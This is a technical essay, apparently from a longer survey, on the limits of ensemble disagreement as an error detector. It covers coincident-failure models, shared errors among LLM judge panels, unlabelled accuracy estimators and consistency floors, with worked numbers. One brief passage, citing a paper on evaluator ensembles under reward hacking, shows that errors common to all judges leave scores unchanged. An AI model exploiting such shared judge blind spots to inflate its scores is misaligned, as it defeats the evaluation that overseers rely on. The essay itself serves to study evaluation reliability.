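Either of two disagreeing members may be the wrong one, so their disagreement rate is 2E[θ(1 − θ)]. Dividing this rate by the average error rate gives the disagreement–error ratio. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio to bound how much a majority vote improves on its average member. With two possible answers, the exposed share is half the ratio. The two members must be different. Drawing both at random, with replacement, from a finished ensemble of five picks the same member twice in a fifth of the draws. A member always agrees with itself, so the ratio comes out a fifth too low.

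The exposed share also has a simple form in terms of ρ, the correlation between two members' errors:

exposed share with one other member = (1 − E[θ]) × (1 − ρ)

In Eckhardt and Lee's example with seventeen programs, two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. But ρ is only about 0.03, and a second program is right on 97 per cent of the inputs where the first one fails. So dependence can make a reliability estimate badly wrong while hiding very little of the error from disagreement.

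With m members, an error stays hidden only if all m − 1 others make it too:

exposed share with m members = E[θ(1 − θ^(m−1))] ÷ E[θ]

As m grows, θ^(m−1) shrinks to zero on every input except those where θ is exactly 1. On those inputs, every member that the process could produce is wrong. If P(θ = 1) is the fraction of such inputs, then

ceiling on the exposed share = 1 − P(θ = 1) ÷ E[θ]

No finite ensemble can show that θ is exactly 1. If θ is 0.99, five members will all be wrong 95 per cent of the time, and even a hundred will all be wrong 37 per cent of the time. In an ensemble of ordinary size, disagreement therefore misses errors on inputs that nearly every possible member gets wrong almost as often as on inputs that every possible member gets wrong.

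### A thousand questions

Suppose an ensemble answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 900 of them θ is 0.02, on 60 it is 0.4, and on the remaining 40 it is 1. A member makes 82 errors on average: 18 on the easy questions, 24 on the middling ones and 40 on the impossible ones.

One other member exposes 39 per cent of these errors, and four others expose 50 per cent. Even an unlimited number would expose only 51 per cent, because 40 of the 82 errors are on questions that every member gets wrong. In the table, the ensemble flags a question if any two members disagree on it.

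| Members | Exposed share of a member's errors | Questions flagged | Errors of the majority vote | Vote errors with no dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 64 | – | – |
| 5 | 50% | 141 | 59 | 41 |
| 21 | 51% | 371 | 50 | 40 |
| 101 | 51% | 843 | 41 | 40 |
| No limit | 51% | 960 | 40 | 40 |

Beyond five members, the exposed share hardly changes, but the number of flagged questions rises from 141 with five members to 843 with 101. Nearly all the new flags are on easy questions that only one or two members got wrong. With unlimited members, the ensemble flags every question except the 40 impossible ones. A large ensemble therefore needs a stricter flagging rule than a single disagreement, such as a minimum size for the minority.

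Someone who checks the 141 questions flagged by disagreement among five members will find about 18 of the majority vote's 59 errors. As the ensemble grows, the vote makes fewer errors on easy and middling questions, because most members get those right. In the limit, the vote is wrong only on the 40 impossible questions, and disagreement reveals none of those errors.

This result depends on the example having no questions with θ between 0.5 and 1. On such questions a large ensemble votes for the wrong answer, but a minority of its members dissent. Suppose θ is 0.6 on the 60 middling questions. A single member then makes 94 errors on average, a vote of three makes 80, a vote of five makes 81, and the number climbs towards 100 as the ensemble grows. Members dissent on 60 of those 100. Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding programs in their model can help at first and then do harm, even leaving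 the system worse than a single program. They proved that voting improves on a single program, on average, if θ is more often a given distance below 0.5 than the same distance above it. Theisen and colleagues later used a similar condition, called competence.

The average error rate is a poor guide to the exposed share. If θ were 0.082 on all 1,000 questions, a member would again make 82 errors on average, but a second member would expose 92 per cent of them and a large ensemble would expose them all.

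### Members from different sources

Like bias, the limit depends on the process that produces the members. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the programming model to versions written by different methods and shows that mixing methods makes simultaneous failure less likely.

If two sources have error rates θ₁ and θ₂ on the same input, one member from each will both be wrong with probability θ₁θ₂. The square of θ₁ − θ₂ is never negative, so θ₁θ₂ is at most the average of θ₁² and θ₂². A pair with one member from each source therefore fails together no more often than the average for pairs from a single source, and less often whenever the sources' error rates differ on some inputs.

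Suppose a second developer's models also make 82 errors on the 1,000 questions, but only 10 of the 40 impossible questions are impossible for them too. Their error rate on the other 30 is 0.02. Another 30 questions, all easy for the first developer's models, are impossible for the second's, and the middling questions are the same for both. One member from the second developer then exposes 74 per cent of the errors of a member from the first, compared with 39 per cent for another member from the same developer. Unlimited members from both would expose 88 per cent. The improvement comes from the 30 questions that are impossible only for the first developer's models. Errors on the 10 questions that are impossible for both remain hidden.

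### More than two possible answers

Most questions people ask language models have many possible wrong answers. If one member dates a treaty to 1648 and another to 1713, when the right year is 1697, their disagreement exposes both errors. For such questions, the formulas with θ underestimate the share of errors that disagreement exposes, because they count an error as hidden whenever the other members are wrong too.

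The exact version counts each wrong answer separately. Let p(w) be the probability that a random member gives the wrong answer w on some input, so that the values of p(w) add up to θ for that input. All m members give w with probability p(w)^m, so the hidden share is the sum of p(w)^m over all wrong answers, averaged over inputs and divided by E[θ]. As m grows, this share approaches the fraction of inputs on which every member gives the same wrong answer, divided by E[θ], rather than the fraction on which every member is wrong, divided by E[θ].

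Suppose that on 15 of the 40 impossible questions, members choose at random between two equally tempting wrong answers. Two members then disagree on half of those 15, on average. With the rest of the example unchanged, the share of error that one other member exposes rises from 39 to 48 per cent, and the ceiling rises from 51 to 70 per cent.

The exposed share is now more than half the disagreement–error ratio, which is 0.87 here. When two members give different wrong answers, their disagreement counts once in the ratio but exposes two errors. With any number of possible answers, the exposed share for a pair is between half the ratio and the whole ratio.

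Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies the all-wrong rate β, the fraction of inputs on which every member is wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Any method that picks one of the members' answers is wrong on all of these inputs, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. These methods include majority votes, routers that send each question to one model, and cascades that pass a question to a stronger model when a cheaper one has low confidence. A perfect selector would beat the best single member's accuracy by that member's error rate minus β.

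β is only an upper bound on the share of inputs with errors that disagreement cannot detect. Those errors occur where all the members give the same wrong answer, but β also counts inputs where their wrong answers differ. In the example with 15 split questions, β approaches 4 per cent as members are added, but the members all share one wrong answer on only 2.5 per cent of the questions. On the other 1.5 per cent, a reviewer can detect a problem from the disagreement but cannot fix it by choosing among the members' answers, because all of them are wrong.

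Whether that alert is useful depends on what the system can do in response. Eckhardt and Lee counted wrong outputs as failures even when they differed, because a flight-control system may have nothing better to fall back on. Littlewood and colleagues describe a nuclear plant's protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown, so the system fails to act only if both programs fail. If the programs disagree, the plant shuts down without anyone having to establish which is right.

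### Noise in the labels and in the answers

If labels vary, θ has to depend on the label as well as the input. Suppose every member calls the earlier comment offensive, as six in ten annotators would. A random annotator's label then matches either all the members or none, so θ is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Theisen and colleagues define the rate for an input together with its label.

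Averaging over the labels first would give a θ of 0.4. The formula for one other member would then put the exposed share at 60 per cent, although members that always agree expose no error. The calculation wrongly treats the members' errors as independent, when the same label determines whether each member is wrong.

A hundred such comments would produce 40 hidden errors on average, as many as the 40 impossible questions. A count of unanimous mistakes doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, and both lower the ceiling equally. But a better model could answer the impossible questions, whereas the errors on the comments are noise.

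Sampled answers can disagree because of noise in the labels. Suppose a language model has learned the annotators' 60/40 split, and answers "offensive" in 60 per cent of its samples and "not offensive" in the rest. Two samples disagree 48 per cent of the time. Each sample also misses the label 48 per cent of the time, and a second sample reveals half of those errors by disagreeing with the first. This disagreement counts as variance, but it only reflects the noise in the labels, not anything the model has failed to learn.

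The random sampling has added errors, since always answering "offensive" would miss the label only 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote over many samples would remove those extra errors. It would return "offensive" every time, with 40 per cent of the samples giving the other answer, whether or not "offensive" matched the label. In this example the disagreement rate equals the error rate only because the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each label occurs.

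### Why pairs of members are not enough

Researchers usually summarise how much models err together by averaging the correlation between the errors of each pair. When there are two possible answers, that correlation and the average error rate determine exactly how much error disagreement with one other member reveals, but not how much disagreement within a larger ensemble reveals.

The simplest model of the difference is what Chen calls a common shock. With probability π, a question is hard for everyone and all the members err. Otherwise each member errs independently with probability α₀. The all-wrong rate for m members is

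β(m) = π + (1 − π)α₀^m

Adding members drives the second term to zero and leaves π. The per-input error rate θ is 1 on a fraction π of the questions and α₀ on the rest. If π is 0.04 and α₀ is 0.04375, a member makes 82 errors per thousand questions, and with two possible answers the ceiling is 51 per cent, as in the first example. But comparison with just one other member exposes 49 per cent of the errors, up from 39 per cent in that example, because fewer of the avoidable errors fall on the same questions.

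Conversely, two ensembles can have the same pairwise statistics but different ceilings. Suppose θ is about 0.61 on 135 questions and zero on the other 865. As in the ensemble with 40 impossible questions, a member makes about 82 errors, two members disagree on about 64 questions, and one other member exposes 39 per cent of the errors. No statistic on pairs can distinguish the two ensembles. But no question is impossible here, so enough members would expose every error, whereas in the other ensemble they would expose at most 51 per cent. However, this ensemble's majority vote is much worse in the limit, with 135 wrong answers instead of 40.

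Extrapolating from pairs to larger ensembles therefore requires an assumption about the distribution of θ. In one common choice, a single-factor Gaussian copula, a normally distributed factor, such as a question's difficulty, shifts every member's chance of error at once. Chen fits this model to the common-shock model's average error rate and to how often two members err together, so both models give the same β for two members. As the ensemble grows, β falls to zero in the copula model, because each member keeps some chance of being right however hard the question is, and θ never reaches 1. In the common-shock model β falls only to π, so the copula underestimates it by a factor that grows without limit.

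Chen also proves that no formula can recover β from pairs. The proof uses the classical fact that pairwise independence does not guarantee full independence, and applies it to three members, each wrong half the time. Any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so every pair is independent and has a correlation of zero. The table shows three ways this can happen, with full independence in the middle column.

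| Outcome | β = 0 | β = 1/8 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two wrong | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Majority vote wrong | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the three members were independent draws from a single process, zero correlation would make θ constant and β equal to 1/8. The other two columns describe particular trios whose errors are jointly dependent. A few existing models combined into an ensemble are not guaranteed to behave like random draws.

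With two possible answers, disagreement exposes 100 per cent of a member's errors when β is 0, 75 per cent when it is 1/8 and 50 per cent when it is 1/4. The trio's vote is most accurate when β is 1/4, even though disagreement then misses the most error.

Telling the trios apart requires labels. Suppose that, for every pattern of errors the members make, each of the two answers is right half the time. Then all eight combinations of votes are equally common in every trio, so the members are unanimous on a quarter of the questions. These unanimous answers are all right if β is 0, half right if it is 1/8, and all wrong if it is 1/4.

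## What unlabelled agreement can and cannot establish

As with the three trios, many answer keys fit any ensemble's outputs, and the share of its error that disagreement cannot detect depends on which key is correct.

### Changing the answer key

In the earlier example of a thousand yes-or-no questions, five members agree on about 859, and about 41 of those unanimous answers are wrong. If we reversed the answer key for all 859, about 818 of the unanimous answers would be wrong, but the members' outputs would be the same. Anything calculated from the outputs alone has the same value under both keys, so it cannot show which key is right. Vote entropy, for example, measures how evenly a panel of AI judges splits, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that it is zero both when the whole panel is right and when the whole panel is wrong.

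The outputs do limit the possible error rate and exposed share. Two members of that ensemble disagree on about 64 of the thousand questions. One of the two is wrong each time, so each makes 32 of these errors on average. On the other 936 questions, each member may make anywhere from 0 to 936 errors. The average error rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.2 to 96.8 per cent, and the exposed share anywhere from 100 down to 3.3 per cent. The true values in the example are 8.2 and 39 per cent, but the outputs give no reason to prefer these to other values in the ranges.

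Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that a modest assumption about the members' competence is often not enough to narrow the range. They consider panels of language models that label items as positive or negative, such as toxic or harmless text, and ask what share of the items is truly positive. The labels alone are consistent with every share from 0 to 100 per cent, because the models might be responding to something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that truly positive items receive at least as many positive labels as the others doesn't help, because "at least as many" includes "equally many". Labelling more items doesn't help either. Under these conditions, any method that always returns an interval and guarantees 95 per cent coverage must return the entire range from 0 to 100 per cent at least 90 per cent of the time.

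Unlabelled agreement gives informative bounds only when combined with calibration from outside the panel. Suppose every model in the panel labels the same 60 per cent of items positive, and a check against known answers shows that at least 90 per cent of such unanimous positives are correct. Then at least 54 per cent of all items are truly positive, however dependent the models' errors are.

### What comparisons between members cancel

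Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, puts the argument into algebra. Each member's output is the correct value plus two errors, one common to all the members and one of its own:

output of member i = y + k + dᵢ

Subtracting one member's output from another's removes both y and k, and leaves dᵢ − dⱼ.

Suppose two models extract a company's debt from a long document. The correct figure is 100 million dollars, but the software that selects the text leaves out a page describing a 20 million dollar loan. One model also overstates the debt by 1 million and the other understates it by 4 million, so they report 81 million and 76 million. With the missing page, they would have reported 101 million and 96 million. The difference is 5 million in both cases, so comparing the two answers cannot reveal the omission. Gun compares such models to witnesses who all watched an event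 through the same window and could not see whatever it hid.

For yes-or-no answers, each error either flips the answer or leaves it alone. A common error flips every member's answer, so members that matched still match and members that differed still differ. It follows that no statistic built only from pairwise differences depends on the common error, which is Gun's lemma. These statistics include the rate of exact matches, the rate of matches within a fixed distance, the pairwise disagreement rate and the rate of unanimity. They also include the ambiguity, which equals half the average squared difference between two members drawn with replacement.

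The lemma doesn't cover some popular statistics, but an observer using them still can't tell a common error from a real difference in the inputs. If agreement means coming within 5 per cent of the larger figure, then 101 and 96 agree while 81 and 76 disagree. A common error that lowered both figures by 20 would change the result, but so would a true debt that was smaller by 20. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on how often each member answers "yes", so either a common error or a real difference in the inputs can change it.

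*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves the corresponding limit for AI judges' scores in one step. If a response's true quality is raised by some amount and every judge's error is lowered by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. The amount can vary between responses, as long as it averages zero.

When a panel is compared with a stronger outside judge, that judge's own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel. Suppose the errors of any two panel judges have a covariance of 4, and the outside judge's independent errors have a variance of 1. Measured against the outside judge, the covariance appears to be 5, while the disagreement within the panel is unchanged. The paper corrects for this by using two outside judges and calculating the covariance between the panel's errors relative to one and its errors relative to the other. If the outside judges' errors are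 independent of each other and of the panel's, they add nothing to this covariance, and the result is 4. The paper recommends outside checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate model, because two closely related language models are unlikely to have independent errors.

### When disagreement equals error

In some settings, disagreement between networks nevertheless comes close to their error rate. If two networks each err on a fraction ε of the inputs, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0 to 2ε. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that the rate is close to ε for networks trained on separate data sets. Following up on this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that it nearly holds even for networks trained on the same data. The table gives their averages for networks trained to recognise ten kinds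 of object on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

| What differed between the networks | Average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement falls short of error in the last two rows, where the networks share a training set and so share whatever mistakes it causes.

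Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by calibration. They prove that average disagreement equals average error if the ensemble is calibrated class by class. This means that, for every class and every value of q, if we collect the inputs on which a fraction q of the members that the process could produce choose that class, the class is correct on exactly a fraction q of them.

With two classes, calibration makes the members' average error equal to the rate at which two random members disagree. On inputs where 80 per cent of members answer A and 20 per cent answer B, two random members give different answers at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. By calibration, A is right on 80 per cent of these inputs, where 20 per cent of members err, and B is right on the other 20 per cent, where 80 per cent err. The average error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also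 32 per cent. If a share q of members answers A, both rates are 2q(1 − q), so they are equal within every such group of inputs and therefore equal overall. They match because calibration gives the correct label the same distribution within each group as the answer of a random member.

The important case for the hidden share is q = 1, where every possible member answers A. Calibration then requires A to be right every time, so unanimous answers are never wrong and the ceiling on the exposed share is 100 per cent. The theorem gives the error rate from disagreement only because its condition rules out the errors that disagreement cannot reveal.

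Even in a calibrated ensemble, disagreement among a few members misses some errors. With two classes, the disagreement–error ratio is 1 and a pair exposes a share of errors equal to half the ratio, so a second member exposes exactly half of the first member's errors. On inputs where the process splits 80 to 20 between the classes, five members expose 79 per cent. The CIFAR-10 networks choose among ten classes, so the share could be higher. For those that differed only in their starting weights, a second network exposed somewhere between 46 and 91 per cent of a network's errors.

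Equal disagreement and error rates do not prove that an ensemble is calibrated either. If every member in the thousand-question example could answer the same 18 of the 40 impossible questions, a member would make 64 errors on average and two members would disagree on 64 questions, as the theorem would predict. But 22 of those errors would be on questions that every member gets wrong, so disagreement could detect at most 66 per cent of the errors. The totals match because disagreement exceeds error by 22 on the easy and middling questions and falls short by 22 on the impossible ones. In real networks, too, disagreement is higher than error on many inputs and lower on many others. Calibration can explain why these differences cancel, but so can other patterns of error.

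### Checking calibration takes labels

Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement and error differ by at most a particular measure of calibration error. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, this measure was 0.098, so the gap could be at most 9.8 percentage points. The actual gap was 3.0 points. But calculating the bound requires labels for the inputs, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly.

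Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. Jiang and colleagues added the point to their paper as a caveat after reading a draft of the critique. Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof. The rate at which two random members agree is the accuracy the ensemble would have if the labels followed its vote shares, and calibration means that, on average, they do. This argument doesn't require an ensemble, so the theorem applies equally to answers sampled from one calibrated model, as in the earlier example of the offensive comment.

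A user might avoid this circularity by checking calibration on old labelled data and assuming that it carries over to new inputs. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection. They started with the inputs that had the least disagreement, gradually added more disputed ones, and recalculated three measures of calibration error. All three grew as disagreement rose, on both sets of images, and all were worse on CINIC-10. The assumption is therefore least safe when members disagree a lot or the inputs are unfamiliar, which is when a warning would be most useful.

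Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement was close to error on some unfamiliar inputs but not on others. They took networks already trained on a large collection of photographs, trained them further on one style of image, and tested them on another. Disagreement stayed close to error for most combinations of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The exceptions were networks trained further on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained further on sketches and tested on photographs.

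The link between disagreement and error can hold even when calibration, the proposed explanation for it, fails. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration got worse. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, used agreement to rank models on two sets of images where calibration had failed. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.926 on one set and 0.979 on the other, which had much worse calibration. Ranking models is easier than estimating their error rates, though. If every model made the same mistake on an extra tenth of the inputs, the ranking could stay the same while every error estimate was far too low.

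### Estimators that assume independent errors

An older approach replaces calibration with the assumption that observers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses this assumption to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Its model gives each observer separate error rates for each possible true answer. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates from it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to observers with low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

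The role of independence is easiest to see with three members and two possible answers. Members 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both err, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, build on equations of this kind. If errors are independent, e₁₂ can be replaced by e₁e₂. The three pairs then supply three equations in three unknown error rates, and the solution for the first member is

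(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2a₂₃ − 1)

If each pair agrees on 82 per cent of the questions, each member's error rate is either 10 or 90 per cent. Reversing the whole answer key swaps the two solutions, so choosing 10 per cent requires the further assumption that the members are usually right.

Now suppose that the three members all give the same wrong answer on 10 per cent of questions, and each errs independently on 10 per cent of the rest. Their true error rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent, but their agreement also rises, to 83.8 per cent. The estimated error rate falls to 8.9 per cent because the formula counts the shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

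If only some members share errors, the formula can also rank them wrongly. Suppose members 1 and 2 are identical copies, member 3 errs independently of them, and all three have an error rate of 10 per cent. The formula estimates an error rate of zero for the copies and 18 per cent for member 3. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows that, in general, when two sources tend to err together and the model ignores it, estimators of this type overstate the accuracy of those sources and understate the accuracy of a third source that is compared with them.

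Independence of errors is a poor assumption for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items in a thousand, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. Gun fitted Dawid and Skene's model to four language models' yes-or-no readings of company filings. When all four marked a filing "no", the fitted probability that the true answer was "yes" was below one in ten thousand, but full readings of sampled filings gave an estimate of about one in twenty. Gorbett and colleagues used the same model to set a ceiling on false agreement, which occurs when two members accept the same false claim. Two members can't both err more often than the more accurate one errs, so the researchers used the lower of the two estimated error rates as the ceiling. On claims about film reviews, measured false agreement exceeded this estimated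 ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) challenges the three-equation solution because it can give an irrational error rate, whereas the error rate on a finite test is always a whole number of errors divided by a whole number of questions. In the example with shared mistakes, the estimate involves the square root of 0.676, which is irrational, so three members with exactly independent errors could not have those agreement rates under any answer key. An irrational result can reveal that the independence assumption is false, but chance variation in a finite sample will often produce one even when the process that generates the errors is independent.

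*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) likewise rejects the solution for independent classifiers. One problem is that errors can be independent for each true answer without being independent overall, as Eckhardt and Lee illustrated with coins. Dawid and Skene avoid this problem by using separate error rates for each true answer.

The main method of Platanios and colleagues searches for error rates that fit the observed agreement rates, without relying on full independence. Its estimates came within a few per cent of the true accuracy on two real data sets. This is good evidence that the method's assumptions roughly suited those data, but the evidence came from comparing the estimates with known answers.

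More recent estimators are designed to model the shared error. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats AI judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors, including quality and other influences such as a preference for long answers. Under certain conditions, the pattern of scores is enough to separate the factors but not to identify which one is quality. For continuous scores, CARE assumes by default that quality is the factor with the strongest shared influence on the judges, though it can use a small set of human ratings instead. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent compared with other ways of combining the scores, so its assumptions are often useful. But if length influenced the judges more than quality did, the default rule would identify length as quality.

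*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) assumes that true quality and one other factor account for everything the judges have in common. The paper describes this assumption as the empirically fragile part of its model, since judges with the same base model or prompt may well share further errors.

### Opposite claims and the consistency floor

The relabelling argument works because either answer to an isolated question could be right. Logical links between questions can rule out some answer keys. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is wrong about one of them, whichever is true. In a second paper titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used logical constraints to improve accuracy estimates. Gorbett and colleagues use such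 constraints to obtain a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, without assuming anything about whether errors are independent.

Each claim is first paired with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. Two models then judge every claim separately. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The consistency floor is the fraction of pairs on which this happens. Since each pair contains exactly one false claim, the rate of false agreement, meaning the fraction of false claims that both models accept, is at least this high.

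The floor misses some false agreements because a model can accept a false claim in two ways. It may also accept the true claim in the pair, which is a double acceptance, or reject the true claim, which is a flip. A flip is consistent but backwards. If both models flip the same pair, which is a shared flip, their answers look the same without labels as those of two models that judged the pair correctly.

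In Gorbett and colleagues' illustration, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10 per cent. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, which puts the floor at 6 per cent without any labels. In the other 4, at least one model flipped, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, and the error goes undetected.

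The answers also give an upper bound on false agreement: the fraction of pairs in which the models share at least one accepted claim. Suppose that in 80 of the remaining 90 pairs, both models accept the true claim and reject the false one. They then share an accepted claim in 90 pairs, so false agreement could be anywhere from 6 to 90 per cent. In 84 of these pairs they share exactly one, which could be labelled true or false without changing either model's answers. Both ends of the range are therefore possible, and no other calculation from the same answers can narrow it without further assumptions.

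The guarantee depends on the two claims in each pair contradicting each other. If both are true, two models that correctly accept both will count as sharing an error. Gorbett and colleagues had strict logical opposites only for a collection of simple facts. For their other data sets, they built the pairs from the form of the task, for example by pairing the claim that a film review was positive with the claim that it was negative.

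They tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. A model's text output counted as accepting a claim if the model gave "yes" a probability above one half when asked whether the claim was true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on claims with known answers. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor certified.

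| What judged the claims | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text outputs, yes-bias removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes, trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Mass-mean probes, trained on one claim | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Logistic probes, trained on both claims | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |
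| Logistic probes, trained on one claim | 98% | 62% | 60% | 59% |

The first row makes the floor look better than it is. A model that answered "yes" to everything would accept both claims in every pair, and the floor would certify all of its shared errors. The text outputs leaned towards "yes", so they often contradicted themselves by accepting both claims. To remove this bias, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold until its text output accepted claims as often as its mass-mean probe did. The certified share then fell by more than half on the questions about passages and on the implication task.

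Training on both claims has the opposite effect, because it pushes a probe towards consistent answers. On the questions about passages, the floor certified only 5 per cent of the false agreement between mass-mean probes trained this way, and shared flips accounted for 73 per cent. For probes trained on only one claim from each pair, the figures were 20 and 50 per cent. If neither model in a pair ever contradicted itself, the floor would be zero, however many false claims both accepted.

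A user who relies on answers that two models both accept needs to know how often those answers are false. In the illustration with 90 shared answers, 10 are false, or 11 per cent, and the certified floor is 6.7 per cent. With yes-bias removed, typical rates for pairs of text outputs ranged from 8 to 37 per cent across the three data sets other than simple facts, and the certified floor ranged from 2 to 11 per cent. For the probes, the rates were lower, at 5 to 22 per cent, but the certified floor was only 0.5 to 5 per cent.

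## Controlled experiments with known truth or controlled training

Experimenters who control how an ensemble's members are trained can measure much of what the ensemble's outputs alone don't reveal. They can retrain a model repeatedly to see which errors recur every time. If they also create the task, they know the correct answer and the amount of noise for every input.

### Ensembles retrained many times

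Wood and colleagues estimated the terms of their decomposition by retraining. In one experiment, they used bagged regression trees on California Housing, a data set of house prices. They limited each tree to a depth of eight, or at most eight yes-or-no splits per prediction, and then added trees to the ensemble. Average bias and average variance stayed flat because every added tree came from the same process as the others. Diversity rose, and that rise accounted for all of the improvement in the combined prediction. The formula for expected ambiguity, (1 − 1/m)(v − c), predicts how diversity rises as trees are added.

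Changing the members themselves can alter bias, variance and diversity together, as allowing deeper trees did in an ensemble fixed at ten trees. Wood and colleagues also compared ensembles of small neural networks (one layer of 20 units) and larger ones (one layer of 100) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The small networks were much more diverse, but their ensemble was worse because the larger networks had lower average bias and variance. The lower variance goes against the traditional expectation that more flexible models vary more from one training set to the next.

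Which of two ensemble methods is more accurate can depend on ensemble size. On the same digits, scored by majority vote, a random forest was less accurate than bagged trees at first but overtook them as both ensembles grew. The forest's individual trees lost more accuracy to variance, and voting recovered enough of that loss only when the ensemble was large.

However, retraining does not separate bias from noise. Nobody knows the best possible prediction of a Californian house price, so Wood and colleagues measured bias against the recorded labels, and their bias term includes any noise in those labels. Separating the two requires a task in which the experimenter chose the noise.

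### A synthetic function with known noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, used such a task, which they took from earlier work by Rossellini and colleagues. Each input x lies between 0 and 1, and its label is

y = sin(1 ÷ (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation x². The inputs are drawn from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, so they fall near 1 more often than near 0.

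The function is hard to learn on the left and easy on the right. It completes more than seven oscillations between x = 0 and x = 0.4, about six of them before x = 0.1. There is almost no noise there, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 at x = 0.1. Beyond 0.4, the curve slopes gently down from about 0.91 to 0.13, while the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.16 to 1. Only about 3 per cent of inputs fall below 0.1, where the curve is hardest to learn, so a training set of 100 points has about three to cover six oscillations.

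Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of ten neural networks on this task. The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. For each input, each network produced a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance.

On the left, the networks' predictions were systematically wrong but hardly differed from each other. The estimated noise was also far too high in a region with almost no noise. Increasing the number of training points from 50 to 100 and then 500 reduced the disagreement further, but the networks still did not recover the true curve on the left. The paper attributes the error to regularisation, which covers techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. The shortage of training points must have made the error worse.

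### How bias comes to look like noise

The inflated noise estimate follows from the loss that the networks minimise. For a prediction p and an estimated noise variance u, the loss on one label y is

(y − p)² ÷ (2u) + ½ ln u

A small u makes any miss expensive, and a large u incurs the second term. To find the best u for a fixed p, average the loss over the possible labels and set its derivative with respect to u to zero. The solution is the average of (y − p)². That average splits into the true noise variance and the squared distance between the prediction and the true curve f:

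best u = noise variance + (f − p)²

At x = 0.1, for example, the true noise variance is 0.0001. If a network's prediction there is 0.5 too low, the best u is 0.2501, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01. A better model could predict the outcome almost exactly, but a user who saw this estimate would conclude that the outcome is inherently unpredictable. If all ten networks have the same fault, comparing their noise estimates gives no warning either.

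With 100 training points, the variance between the ensemble's members averaged 0.007 over the test inputs, and the bias averaged 0.147. Jiménez and colleagues compare these numbers directly, but variance is in squared units and bias is not. The square of 0.147 is about 0.022, and the average squared bias can't be smaller than that, so it was at least three times the variance. Disagreement measures only the variance, so it could detect at most about a quarter of the error that a perfect model would avoid. With 500 points, the variance was 0.004 and the average bias was 0.100, which puts the limit at about 29 per cent.

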